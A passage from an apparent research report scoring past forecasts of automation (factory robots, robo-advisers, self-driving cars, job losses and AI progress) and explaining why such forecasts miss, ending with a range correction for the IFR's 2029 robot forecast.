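| Value | Cerulli | American robo-advice | 5 | 1 close | +6% |
| Value | BI Intelligence | Worldwide robo-advice | To 2020 | 1 high | About +700% |
| Value | MyPrivateBanking | Worldwide robo-advice | To 2020 | 1 low | Roughly -50% |
| Value | Deloitte | Worldwide robo-advice | 9 | 1 high | Far too high, but no agreed count |
| Value | McKinsey | Worth of automated knowledge work and of robotics | 12 | 2 high | Probably +100% or more |
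| Value | State of AI Report | Investment in humanoids | 1 | 1 low | -53% |
| Dates | Car and technology companies | Self-driving cars and taxis | 4 (median) | 22 high, 1 close | About 5 years (Cruise), at least 6 (Nissan) |
| Jobs | Gartner | US jobs, if "converted" meant lost | 11 | 1 high | -41% |
| Jobs | Forrester | Net loss of US jobs | To 2025 | 1 high | Loss of 7% looks unlikely |
| Jobs | Citi | Bank staff in the US and Europe | 9 | 2 high | -24% to -33% |

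Counted by kind, the forecasts look like this.

| Kind | Too high | Too low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Value | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Dates | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Jobs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 41 | 11 | 9 |

The total of 41 to 11 overstates the evidence that the errors run in one direction. The 22 car forecasts come from one collection, whose compilers warned that it might be biased, and they all depended on the same technology being ready at about the same time, so they are closer to one error than to 22 independent ones. Without them the count is 19 to 11, and a fair coin tossed 30 times gives at least 19 heads about one time in ten. Even that count overstates the evidence, because a single boom or slump can throw off several of the IFR's overlapping forecasts at once.

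The IFR's forecasts were too high ten times, too low nine times and close six times. Those from everyone else, excluding the car companies, were too high nine times, too low twice and close twice. The IFR publishes a number every year whether or not it is exciting, but a one-off forecast usually becomes well known because its number is startling. A search for famous forecasts will therefore find mostly high ones. In 2015, for example, A.T. Kearney's robo-advice figure spread further than Cerulli's, which was much more accurate. The nine-to-two split probably overstates how often one-off forecasts are too high, though it may be a fair guide to the ones that reach the public.

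Forecasts that were too high also missed by more than those that were too low. The three worst overestimates were about five, six and eight times the outcome, while in the worst underestimate the outcome was a little over twice the forecast.

### Long-range forecasts in other fields

In a larger sample, forecasts were as likely to be early as late. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all made at least ten years ahead. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, chose the documents and commissioned the study. Researchers could establish the outcome of 435 forecasts, and Mullins analysed 423 after dropping 12 outliers. About 36% were right.

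A forecast counted as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would count as right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. A 30-year forecast could miss by nine years and still count as right, while Cruise's two-year forecast of robotaxis "at scale" would have had a margin of about seven months.

Success rates barely changed with the forecast horizon, at 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 37% for longer forecasts. The allowed margin of error widens with the horizon, which favours the longest forecasts, but Mullins also found no trend when plotting the errors in years against the horizon.

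The balance between early and late errors is less reassuring than it sounds, because Mullins could measure timing errors only for the 236 of the 423 events that had happened. The comparison leaves out the rest, including forecasts of events still to come, which are too early by definition. On this method, Nissan's forecast that cars would drive themselves in cities by 2020 would not count as a timing error until such cars arrive.

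The method of forecasting made more difference.

| Method | Forecasts | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 78 | 49% |
| Judging a trend without numbers | 36 | 42% |
| Computer and economic models | 107 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% |
| Random guess | – | 21% |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% |

Mullins concludes that every method beats a random guess, but the statistical test doesn't support that for expert opinion. It checked whether each method did clearly worse than guessing, and failing to show that experts did worse doesn't show that they did better. The expert forecasts are also weak evidence about experts in general, because all but one came from a single 1964 study by the research organisation RAND. The accuracy of the trend forecasts varied widely by document. NASA's were right 68% of the time, the UN's urban population forecasts 43%, and the UN food agency's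 forecasts 20%.

These results may not apply to banks and consultancies. Ten of the 16 documents came from governments or international bodies, and none came from a bank, a consultancy or a market-research firm. The documents' writers were not trying to sell research or win clients. Population was the most common subject, and it changes slowly. Economic forecasts, which most resemble forecasts of jobs, were right least often, at 18%. The advantage of trends over experts seems the finding most likely to apply to banks and consultancies, because a straight line also matched the IFR's three-year robot forecasts.

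Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) studied only technology forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, an earlier paper that Mullins co-wrote. They too found early and late errors equally common and numerical methods most accurate, but in their sample shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones. The two studies can both be right about horizon, because Mullins's shortest forecasts were for ten years ahead, and accuracy may fall over the first several years and then level off. The IFR's errors, which grew with the horizon up to three years ahead, fit the first part of that pattern.

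Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. The robotaxi forecasts illustrate the difference, since the companies were right that driverless taxis would come but mostly wrong about the year. The study also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, which is harder to reconcile with the record. The researchers found nothing in the data to explain why.

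A much older list supports the part about computers. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely. The share was about 80% in computing and communications, and no other field did better than 50%. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the predictions. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) considers this extreme overconfidence, since about 45% came true, but notes that nobody asked other experts at the time, so there are no other forecasts to compare these with.

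The computing forecasts had an advantage over market forecasts because they could be rated highly without giving numbers. The panel gave one of its best ratings to "pervasive business use of computers", which doesn't specify how many computers or what share of businesses. A list of coming inventions also can't be too low in the way a sales forecast can, because the panel could mark it down for including things that never arrived, such as human hibernation, but not for leaving things out.

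### Forecasts that were far too low

The most famous forecast that was too low is about mobile phones. In the usual story, McKinsey told AT&T in the early 1980s that there would be only 900,000 mobile phones by 2000, so AT&T stayed out of the market. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, an article in the newsletter So What?, tells it this way and cites McKinsey's website, but no original document.

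Other accounts attribute the number to AT&T. According to *McCaw/AT&T History*, the cable-television owner Craig McCaw found it in 1981 in projections that AT&T had filed with the US Federal Communications Commission. Sisodia, a business professor writing in the 1990s, credited AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs. These accounts would be consistent if McKinsey had prepared the figure for AT&T, but none of them cites a McKinsey report. They also differ on what the number measured. The newsletter describes a worldwide forecast, and the other two describe American subscribers.

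The forecast was badly wrong, whoever made it. According to Time's *Shocker*, the FCC counted 109 million American users in 2000, so the forecast was 99% too low. The trade publication RCR Wireless reports that subscribers passed one million less than four years after the service began in October 1983, about 13 years ahead of the forecast. Yet in 1981 the forecast of 900,000 users looked large enough to persuade McCaw to apply for licences, then priced at about $4.50 for each person in the area covered. He used AT&T's figures to convince bankers to lend to him. In 1989 his company paid $350 a person for another firm's licences.

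Motorola, whose engineers had built the first handheld mobile phone, did no better. In 1980 it forecast 207,399 phones in ten large American markets for 2000. The national total was more than 500 times that, although it covers far more than ten markets. Forecasts improved once there was a market to measure. According to RCR Wireless' *60 Million Plus People Will Subscribe to Cellular by 2000, EMCI Predicts*, the research firm EMCI expected in 1995 that cellular and similar services would have 80 million users by 2000. That forecast was 27% too low.

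Asking customers didn't help much either. In early 2000, 23% of American adults told Gallup that they would never get a mobile phone, according to Gallup's *Misjudging Cellphone Adoption*. A.T. Kearney's survey about robo-advisers instead overestimated adoption.

Stories like these don't show that forecasts are generally too low, because they begin with a technology that everyone now owns.

### The official job projections

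The Bureau of Labor Statistics evaluates its own occupational projections and publishes the results. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* covers 2014 to 2024. The bureau was right 86% of the time about whether an occupational group would grow or shrink. It projected average growth of 6.5%, but actual growth was 12.9%, so the projected level of employment was about 6% too low.

Its benchmark assumes that every occupation keeps the same share of total employment. BLS beat that benchmark in 475 of 820 detailed occupations, or 58%, and its total error was 7% smaller for those occupations and 17% smaller for the 22 broad groups. That is a modest gain for a large staff with access to the best employment data in the country, but most of the forecasts above failed badly over the same ten-year horizon.

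BLS did better in the kinds of work where forecasters most expected automation. The share of factory production jobs changed by 0.84 percentage points, and BLS's error was only 0.29 points. The share of office and administrative jobs changed by 2.07 points, and its error was 1.44. If BLS underestimated both changes, it foresaw about two-thirds of the change in production and less than a third in office work.

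BLS projections have long been too cautious about the size of change. Veneri (1997), a BLS economist, found that the bureau's projections for 1995 got the direction right for all nine major occupational groups but underestimated employment in six. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, estimates that BLS has historically understated shifts in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. For example, BLS projected 23% growth for data scientists, but their number grew by 553%.

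The bureau's projection of total employment was too low for 2014 to 2024 but too high for 2008 to 2018. Gartner and Citi erred in the opposite direction from the bureau on the mix of jobs, forecasting far more change than happened. The bureau's projections would have been a much safer guide than theirs to the number of bank tellers or truck drivers, but a poor guide to which small occupations were about to grow rapidly.

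### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Roboticist Rodney Brooks co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He predicted that some events would happen by a certain year, but that most would happen "no earlier than" a certain year.

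In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up well but had been slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought them gloomy. His biggest surprise was that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket flew more often than he had expected. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later, growth of 38% a year. He had made no prediction about it, so it doesn't count against him.

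In mid-2026 Brooks settled several of his predictions early, as he explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had said driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo is in only 15 cities, so that prediction looks safe. He had also said electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was less than 8.5%.

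A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes early, so anyone who picks late enough dates will score well wherever progress is slow. Such predictions help readers decide whether to wait, but are little help in deciding when to act. Brooks's "by" dates are a harder test, and he has missed at least one. He expected regular tourist flights to the edge of space, more than one a week, by 2026.

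Brooks also scores himself generously on one robotaxi prediction. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo's service appears to do that already. Brooks objects that its cars still depend on remote staff who can step in, which is not what companies had promised. But he agreed to count services with remote help for the 50-city prediction. If he applied the same rule here, the 2032 prediction would be at least six years too late.

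Few commercial forecasters allow this kind of checking. The State of AI Report (2026) does, and it never edits the original wording of its predictions. Of its 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, it graded 31 as hits, eight as partly right and 20 as misses. Of ten predictions made in 2025, only two were clear hits. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* reviews only some of the firm's hits and misses, so readers can't work out a success rate.

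### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same precisely worded questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. A 2022 tournament included 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

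Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 32 times as much and the median expert 60 times as much.

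The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Their individual members did not beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend. The IFR's forecasts also failed to beat a straight-line trend.

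AI revenue is a closer measure of adoption than test scores are. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. Their median forecasts of test scores for the end of 2025 were mostly good. However, they expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, which was 47% below the actual $30.4 billion. Part of the miss came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still 37% too low.

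More recent surveys show the same tendency to underestimate AI capability. In April and May 2026, experts estimated how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Their median estimate was 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

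The boldest forecasters are the exceptions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and only slightly so. What they expected within six months generally took between six and 18. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, also predicted progress that was too fast. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), put actual progress on its measurable predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and later at about 75%. At 75%, something forecast for two years ahead takes two years and eight months.

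These are mostly forecasts of what AI can do, and the car forecasts show how long a working technology can take to spread. Someone could underestimate AI's abilities and still overestimate how many firms will have reorganised around it by 2030. Revenue is the best evidence against assuming that adoption will be overestimated, but it covers only three companies for one year.

AI systems now forecast ordinary tournament questions about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin far too small to rule out chance. The professionals had won clearly a year earlier. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that the open problem is how quickly this skill fades on less familiar kinds of question, such as what would follow if a particular event happened.

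## Why do these forecasts miss?

Forecasts of automation miss for several reasons, only some of which make them too high. Early figures are a poor guide to how far a technology will spread, so they can lead to large errors in both directions. Forecasts lean optimistic mostly because forecasters treat a working demonstration as a finished product and count what machines could do without counting what it costs to put them to work. Business incentives make long-range forecasts more optimistic, but they don't explain the forecasts that were too low.

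### Early data fit many different futures

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the odds of use (the share who use the technology divided by the share who don't) grow by the same factor every year. At a 1% share the odds are 1 to 99. If they double each year, the share reaches 7.5% after three years and 91% after ten. If they grow by half each year, it reaches 3.3% after three years and 37% after ten.

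The last column of the table adds a technology that only 20% of companies will ever want. Its share, divided by the gap between that share and 20%, also doubles each year.

| Years after reaching 1% | Odds double | Odds grow by half | Odds double, but use stops at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 24% | 7.1% | 13% |
| 10 | 91% | 37% | 20% |

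A random survey of 1,000 companies would have a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points in the first year, which is too large to distinguish any of these curves. By the third year, such a survey could distinguish the slow curve from the others. The first and last columns would still be hard to tell apart, even though nearly all companies eventually adopt one technology and a fifth adopt the other.

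Early data on an S-curve contain a lot of information about the initial growth rate and very little about the ceiling or the turning point, and this reverses only after the turning point has passed, according to *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021). Sandberg and colleagues also found that people who fit S-curves to early data tend to place the turning point too close to the present. One paper from July 2020 predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide in total, and about a year later the count was at least ten times as high. Part of the problem is the fitting procedure. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows.

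Fitting a curve to early data tends to give forecasts that are too low, while simply extending early growth tends to give forecasts that are too high. Both errors occurred in markets that barely existed when the forecasts were made. The forecast of 900,000 American mobile phones was 99% too low, and A.T. Kearney's forecast for robo-advisers was 378% too high. The IFR's three-year forecasts for factory robots, which had been on sale for decades, were typically off by 18%.

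Current work on AI has the same problem. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), a study of how AI agents may affect jobs in different regions, compares several estimates of the logistic growth rate. Nine years of McKinsey's company survey give 0.25, or 28% annual growth in the odds of use. Job adverts on Indeed give 0.13, or 14% a year. For its first tier of regions, the study uses 0.85, which more than doubles the odds every year. Starting from a 1% share, the three rates lead to shares of 11%, 3.6% and 98% after ten years.

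The researchers chose a higher rate than the survey's because McKinsey's question covers all kinds of AI, and agents are newer and may spread faster. That doesn't justify 0.85 in particular. They point to a 9.3% fall in administrative employment in the San Francisco area in the year to early 2025, but a downturn in local technology firms could also have caused it.

### A demonstration is not a product

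A product has to cope with situations that never come up in a demonstration, which takes place on a route or in a room that its makers chose. A self-driving car with a 1% chance per mile of meeting something it can't handle would complete a ten-mile demonstration about nine times out of ten. But Waymo drives about 360,000 miles a day in California, and at that failure rate its cars would get stuck 3,600 times a day. Cars a thousand times more reliable would still get stuck three or four times a day.

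Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-made summary of a 2026 talk, reports that the team met its first demonstration goals in about a year and a half but took about 15 more years to build a large service. The public got its first driverless rides in 2020, a decade after the demonstration. Anyone who judged progress by the first 18 months would have expected those rides much sooner.

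Rare situations account for much of the delay, and some appear only when there are many cars. Brooks describes a power cut in December 2025 that left traffic lights dark across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm. That had worked in smaller outages, but this time the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. A trial with a few dozen cars would not have found the problem. As the service spread to 15 cities, its cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

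Later companies may not need as long. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues that better AI alone won't be enough. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting that a single neural network can turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo tried this approach and found that it fell short of its safety standard. Thirumalai has the experience to judge, but Axios points out that a long and expensive route also suits the company with the biggest head start.

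A demonstration can eventually become a working product. Waymo (2026) reports that over more than 220 million driverless miles, its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. The car companies were wrong mainly about how long driverless cars would take to develop.

Humanoid robots are earlier on the same path. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that forecasters confuse the speed of research, of hype, of deployment at scale and of change in the whole economy. In a companion post he complains that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. In 2019 a car maker and a robot company filmed a humanoid carrying a parcel from a van to a front step, and he thinks the industry is not much closer to doing that for real. Brooks has an interest, because his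 own company sells wheeled warehouse robots, but he has also been too hopeful himself, expecting research on robots that help elderly people in and out of bed to get far more money than it did.

### Working machines still have to be worth buying

Estimates of exposure leave out cost, and forecasters who try to include it have struggled. *Which Tasks Are Cost-Effective to Automate with Computer Vision?* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 McKinsey report that put AI adoption among businesses at 4% to 55%, a range too wide to plan with.

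*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) explains how cost slows adoption. It treats automation as a choice of how accurate a system to buy. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more, because each improvement needs more data and computing than the last. A company stops paying for accuracy when the next improvement costs more than the wages it would save.

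In a hypothetical example, a company spends $100,000 a year on wages for one task and can buy a system that does 80%, 95% or all of the task.

| Share of the task done by AI | Yearly cost of the system | Wages still paid | Total for one company | Total each if ten companies share the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
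| 95% | $60,000 | $5,000 | $65,000 | $11,000 |
| 100% | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $20,000 |

On its own, the company does best with the 80% system and a person to do the rest. If ten companies share the cost, the 95% system is cheapest. Full automation is not the best choice in either case, even though it is technically possible and, when shared, much cheaper than using no AI.

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting products, using a survey of 3,778 experts on how accurate a system would need to be. They found that only about 11% of the pay for those tasks was worth automating for individual firms. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024; reported in Fortune, 2024) had earlier estimated 23%. The figure evidently depends on the model, but under either one, a forecast that equated exposure with adoption would have been at least four times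 too high.

Both studies cover computer vision, where a firm often has to train its own system. A chatbot comes already trained, and its maker spreads the cost over millions of customers, so the shared column of the example fits it better. That helps explain why chatbots spread through offices so much faster than robots did through factories. The 20 years or more that Brooks's rule allows for software to scale up also looks too long for chatbots.

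Firms take longer to put the software to good use than to buy it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that AI adoption among the largest American companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022 but has been slow outside the technology sector. Among firms that built AI deeply into their work, profitability followed a J-curve, falling before it rose. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on records from the business version of ChatGPT, describes firms as still learning where the tool fits into their work. A forecaster who assumed that rapid adoption would bring immediate economic gains, as one might have done with McKinsey's forecast of trillions of dollars for 2025, would have been years early.

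### Old equipment stays in use

Long-lived equipment slows adoption further. Litman (2026) concludes in *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* that a new vehicle technology normally needs three to five decades to reach 90% of the cars on the road. Automatic transmissions needed about 50 years to reach 90% of new American cars, and they still have only about half the market worldwide. Navigation systems took more than 30 years to spread. Air bags took 25 years, from 1973 to 1998, and the last step was a federal law that made them compulsory, so regulation can speed up adoption as well as delay it.

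Much of the difference between forecasts comes from how slowly cars are replaced. If the share of new cars with some feature rose steadily from zero to half over 15 years, Americans would buy about 60 million cars with the feature at today's 16 million sales a year, but only a fifth of the cars on their roads would have it. Forecasts of the feature's share of sales, of the fleet and of miles driven can therefore all be right and still differ widely. Its share of miles rises faster than its share of the fleet because people drive new cars more. By Litman's figures, cars over ten years old make up about half of the fleet but cover only 20% of the miles.

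Litman expects about half of new cars to be autonomous by 2045, and half of all cars on the road by 2060. His estimate for the 2030s, 2 to 5% of new sales, is in line with the World Economic Forum's 4% for 2035. However, his historical precedents are a better guide to private cars than to robotaxis, because robotaxi companies can add cars without waiting for people to scrap their old ones. Precedents of slow adoption can also go out of date. His report still puts electric cars at about 1% of sales, far below their American share in 2025.

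### Machines take over tasks, not whole jobs

Many forecasts infer the share of jobs that will be lost from the share of tasks that machines can do. The O\*NET database lists an average of 18.5 tasks for each occupation. Automating one or two of them changes the job, but someone still has to do the rest. Litman makes the same point about professional drivers, who also load goods, help passengers and look after the vehicle.

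The effect of automation on jobs also depends on how customers respond, which few job forecasts since 2013 tried to predict. Suppose software cuts the labour needed for each insurance claim by 20%. If the service becomes cheaper and customers make 25% more claims, the insurer needs as many staff as before, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If the number of claims stays the same, a fifth of the work disappears.

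Li and colleagues summarise two 2025 studies that show an even looser link between tasks and jobs. Autor and Thompson found that the effect depends on which tasks are automated. When automation removes the simple parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, so pay rises and employment falls. When it removes the expert parts, as satellite navigation did with the hardest part of a taxi driver's training, more people can do the job, so pay falls and employment rises. Hampole and colleagues found that firms needed fewer workers when average AI exposure was higher, but could need more when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers moved to the others.

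An exposure score that averages over all the tasks in a job can't capture either effect. This may be one reason the scores ranked occupations fairly well but gave little indication of how many jobs would be lost.

### Do incentives explain the optimism?

Litman argues that most of the optimistic forecasts of self-driving cars come from people with a financial interest in the industry, and cites RethinkX, the fund manager ARK Investment Management and McKinsey as examples.

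The best evidence about incentives comes from research on stock analysts, because they make thousands of forecasts that researchers can score. *Analyst Conflicts and Research Quality* (Agrawal and Chen, 2012) covers more than 170,000 forecasts of quarterly earnings and 38,000 of long-term growth, made by about 3,000 analysts between 1994 and 2003. It also includes data on how much of each employer's revenue came from investment banking and from trading commissions.

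Agrawal and Chen found that analysts' quarterly earnings forecasts were no more biased or inaccurate at firms with larger conflicts of interest. Long-term growth forecasts were more optimistic at firms that depended more on trading commissions, but not at those that depended more on investment banking. An optimistic forecast can bring in commissions by persuading anyone to buy a share, while a pessimistic one mostly matters to people who already own it. Agrawal and Chen suggest that analysts protect their reputations when the next earnings report will soon expose a mistake, and are less careful when it won't. Ergungor, Madureira and colleagues similarly found, in *Banking Relationships and Sell-Side Research* (2011), that analysts at banks that lent to a company forecast its earnings more accurately than others did, but were too optimistic about its long-term growth.

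A forecast of the robot market in 2035 is much more like a long-term growth forecast than a quarterly one, because nobody can check it for years, and by then the analyst may have changed jobs. It is therefore reasonable to expect some extra optimism in banks' long-range technology reports, although none of this research tested those reports directly.

Penalties seem to reduce the bias. In 2003, American regulators punished large investment banks for publishing flattering research to win business, in a settlement that eventually covered 12 banks. Larocque (2017) reports in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* that analysts' extra optimism towards their banks' clients fell by as much as 81% at those 12 banks after the settlement. It persisted at other banks, even though new industry-wide rules applied to them too. The problem continued into the 2010s. Dambra, Field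 and colleagues (2018) found that analysts became more optimistic when they took part in share offerings, and that investors who bought after their first reports lost over 3% by the company's next earnings release.

The special restrictions on the 12 banks are now ending. The SEC announced its consent in *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and a court has since approved the change. Cook, who heads FINRA, which oversees American brokers, argues in *Time to Move On* that nothing important is lost. FINRA's Rule 2241 separates research from banking at the 12 banks and more than 250 other firms. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, thinks the change could corrupt research again. Larocque's finding that industry-wide rules did little gives Levitt some support, but it concerns the rules before 2010, and Rule 2241 dates from 2015.

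Even among analysts, optimism has sources other than business ties. Agrawal and Chen cite a study in which firms with an investment bank made less optimistic forecasts than brokers without one. Knowledge at Wharton describes earlier findings that analysts with no banking link to a company could be as optimistic as those with one, perhaps because they hoped to win its business later.

The record only partly supports Litman's charge that commercial incentives make forecasts too optimistic. The median horizon of company forecasts for self-driving cars was only two years shorter than that of published research, so incentives can account for about two years of the error, but Nissan's forecast for city driving is already six years late. University researchers, who weren't selling cars, were also far too optimistic.

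Incentives explain even less about forecasts that were too low. Motorola made mobile phones and had a strong incentive to forecast a large market, yet its forecast for 2000 was far too low. The IFR represents robot makers, yet its forecasts have been too low almost as often as too high. Incentives also don't explain why Cerulli's forecast came close and A.T. Kearney's didn't, since both firms sold advice or research to the financial industry and forecast the same market in the same year.

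Litman's choice of experts also weakens his case. The "objective experts" he quotes as doubting that fully driverless cars were close include the heads of Toyota's research institute and Uber's self-driving laboratory, who both worked for companies with a large stake in the technology.

### Shocks and borrowed starting points

Economic shocks cause some large misses, but not always in the same direction. The trade conflict of 2018 and 2019 cut robot sales, and pandemic demand for electronics then raised them to a record. Policy can also raise and then lower sales within a year. Electric cars reached a record 10.5% of American sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to Brooks, because buyers hurried to use subsidies that were about to end. Their share then fell, and in 2026 manufacturers cut production. A forecast that extended the record quarter would have been too high, and one that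 started from the slump might turn out too low.

Borrowing numbers from other forecasts does more lasting damage because it hides how little evidence there is. If nine forecasters make independent errors of about 30%, some high and some low, their average forecast will typically be off by only about 10%. If all nine start from the same baseline and it is 30% too high, their average will also be 30% too high, and their agreement will make it look reliable.

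This kind of copying recurs throughout the record, from the recycled forecasts of self-driving cars to the national studies that reused Frey and Osborne's job scores along with their doubtful labels. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* checks its growth rate partly against McKinsey's survey, in which the meaning of "AI" changed between 2018 and 2026. Any forecast that reuses that rate will also carry over the change in definition.

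## Can the old record be used to correct a current forecast?

Past errors can be used to correct a current forecast when the forecaster has published the same kind of number for many years. Applied to the IFR's forecast of 806,000 industrial robot installations in 2029, they give a range of about 590,000 to 1.24 million, with a middle value of 760,000. So few forecasts of self-driving cars and humanoid robots have reached their target dates that past errors show little more than whether to adjust a current forecast up or down, and there are no measured errors for forecasts of jobs lost to automation. AI may also spread differently from earlier machines, which would make the old errors a poor guide to it.

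### From past errors to a range

Planners call this method reference-class forecasting. They collect similar finished projects and compare the results with the plans, instead of studying the details of the new project. Flyvbjerg, in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, blames the poor record of transport forecasts on optimism and on planners who misrepresent the numbers for political reasons. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in April 2005.

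Statisticians do something similar to put a range around a forecast. *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2020) describes how they run a forecasting model on successive stretches of old data, compare each forecast with what followed, and use the spread of the errors as the range for the next one. The IFR has published real forecasts for years, so there is no need to rerun a model.

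Forecast errors here are measured as a share of the outcome, so a new forecast is corrected by dividing it by one plus the past error. If the 2029 forecast of 806,000 installations is 36% too high, as the 2020 forecast was, the outcome will be 806,000 / 1.36, or about 590,000. If it is 35% too low, as the 2016 forecast was, the outcome will be 806,000 / 0.65, or 1.24 million. Adding and subtracting 36% instead would give a range of 516,000 to 1.1 million, which is too low at both ends.

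Past errors used to correct a new forecast must come from forecasts made the same number of years ahead. The slides for Müller's 2022 report forecast 570,000 installations for that year, 614,000 for 2023, 653,000 for 2024 and 690,000 for 2025. These forecasts were too high by 3%, 13%, 20% and 15%, respectively. A range based on errors in same-year forecasts would be far too narrow for a forecast three years ahead.

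### The IFR's 806,000 robots

The table applies each of the nine three-year errors to the International Federation of Robotics' forecast for 2029. For 2025 it uses the slides' exact forecast of 690,000 instead of the rounded 700,000, which lowers that error from 17% to 15%.

| Past forecast for | Its error | Installations in 2029 if the error recurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +36% | 590,000 |
| 2021 | +22% | 660,000 |
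| 2025 | +15% | 700,000 |
| 2019 | +11% | 730,000 |
| 2022 | +6% | 760,000 |
| 2018 | -5% | 850,000 |
| 2024 | -8% | 880,000 |
| 2017 | -26% | 1,090,000 |
| 2016 | -35% | 1,240,000 |

The middle value is 6% below the IFR's forecast, so the correction widens the forecast much more than it lowers it. The straight-line benchmark gives about 770,000.

If the new forecast is of the same kind as the nine old ones, each of the ten is equally likely to have the largest error. The range of 590,000 to 1.24 million is then an 80% range, because installations have a one in ten chance of ending up above it and the same chance of ending up below it. It runs from no growth since 2025 to a doubling in four years.

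The true uncertainty could be larger. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warns that such ranges tend to be too narrow, because models usually fit old data better than they forecast new data. The IFR's errors avoid that problem because they all come from real forecasts. But the forecasts overlap, so one boom or slump affects several of them, and the nine errors from about 13 years include perhaps three independent ones.

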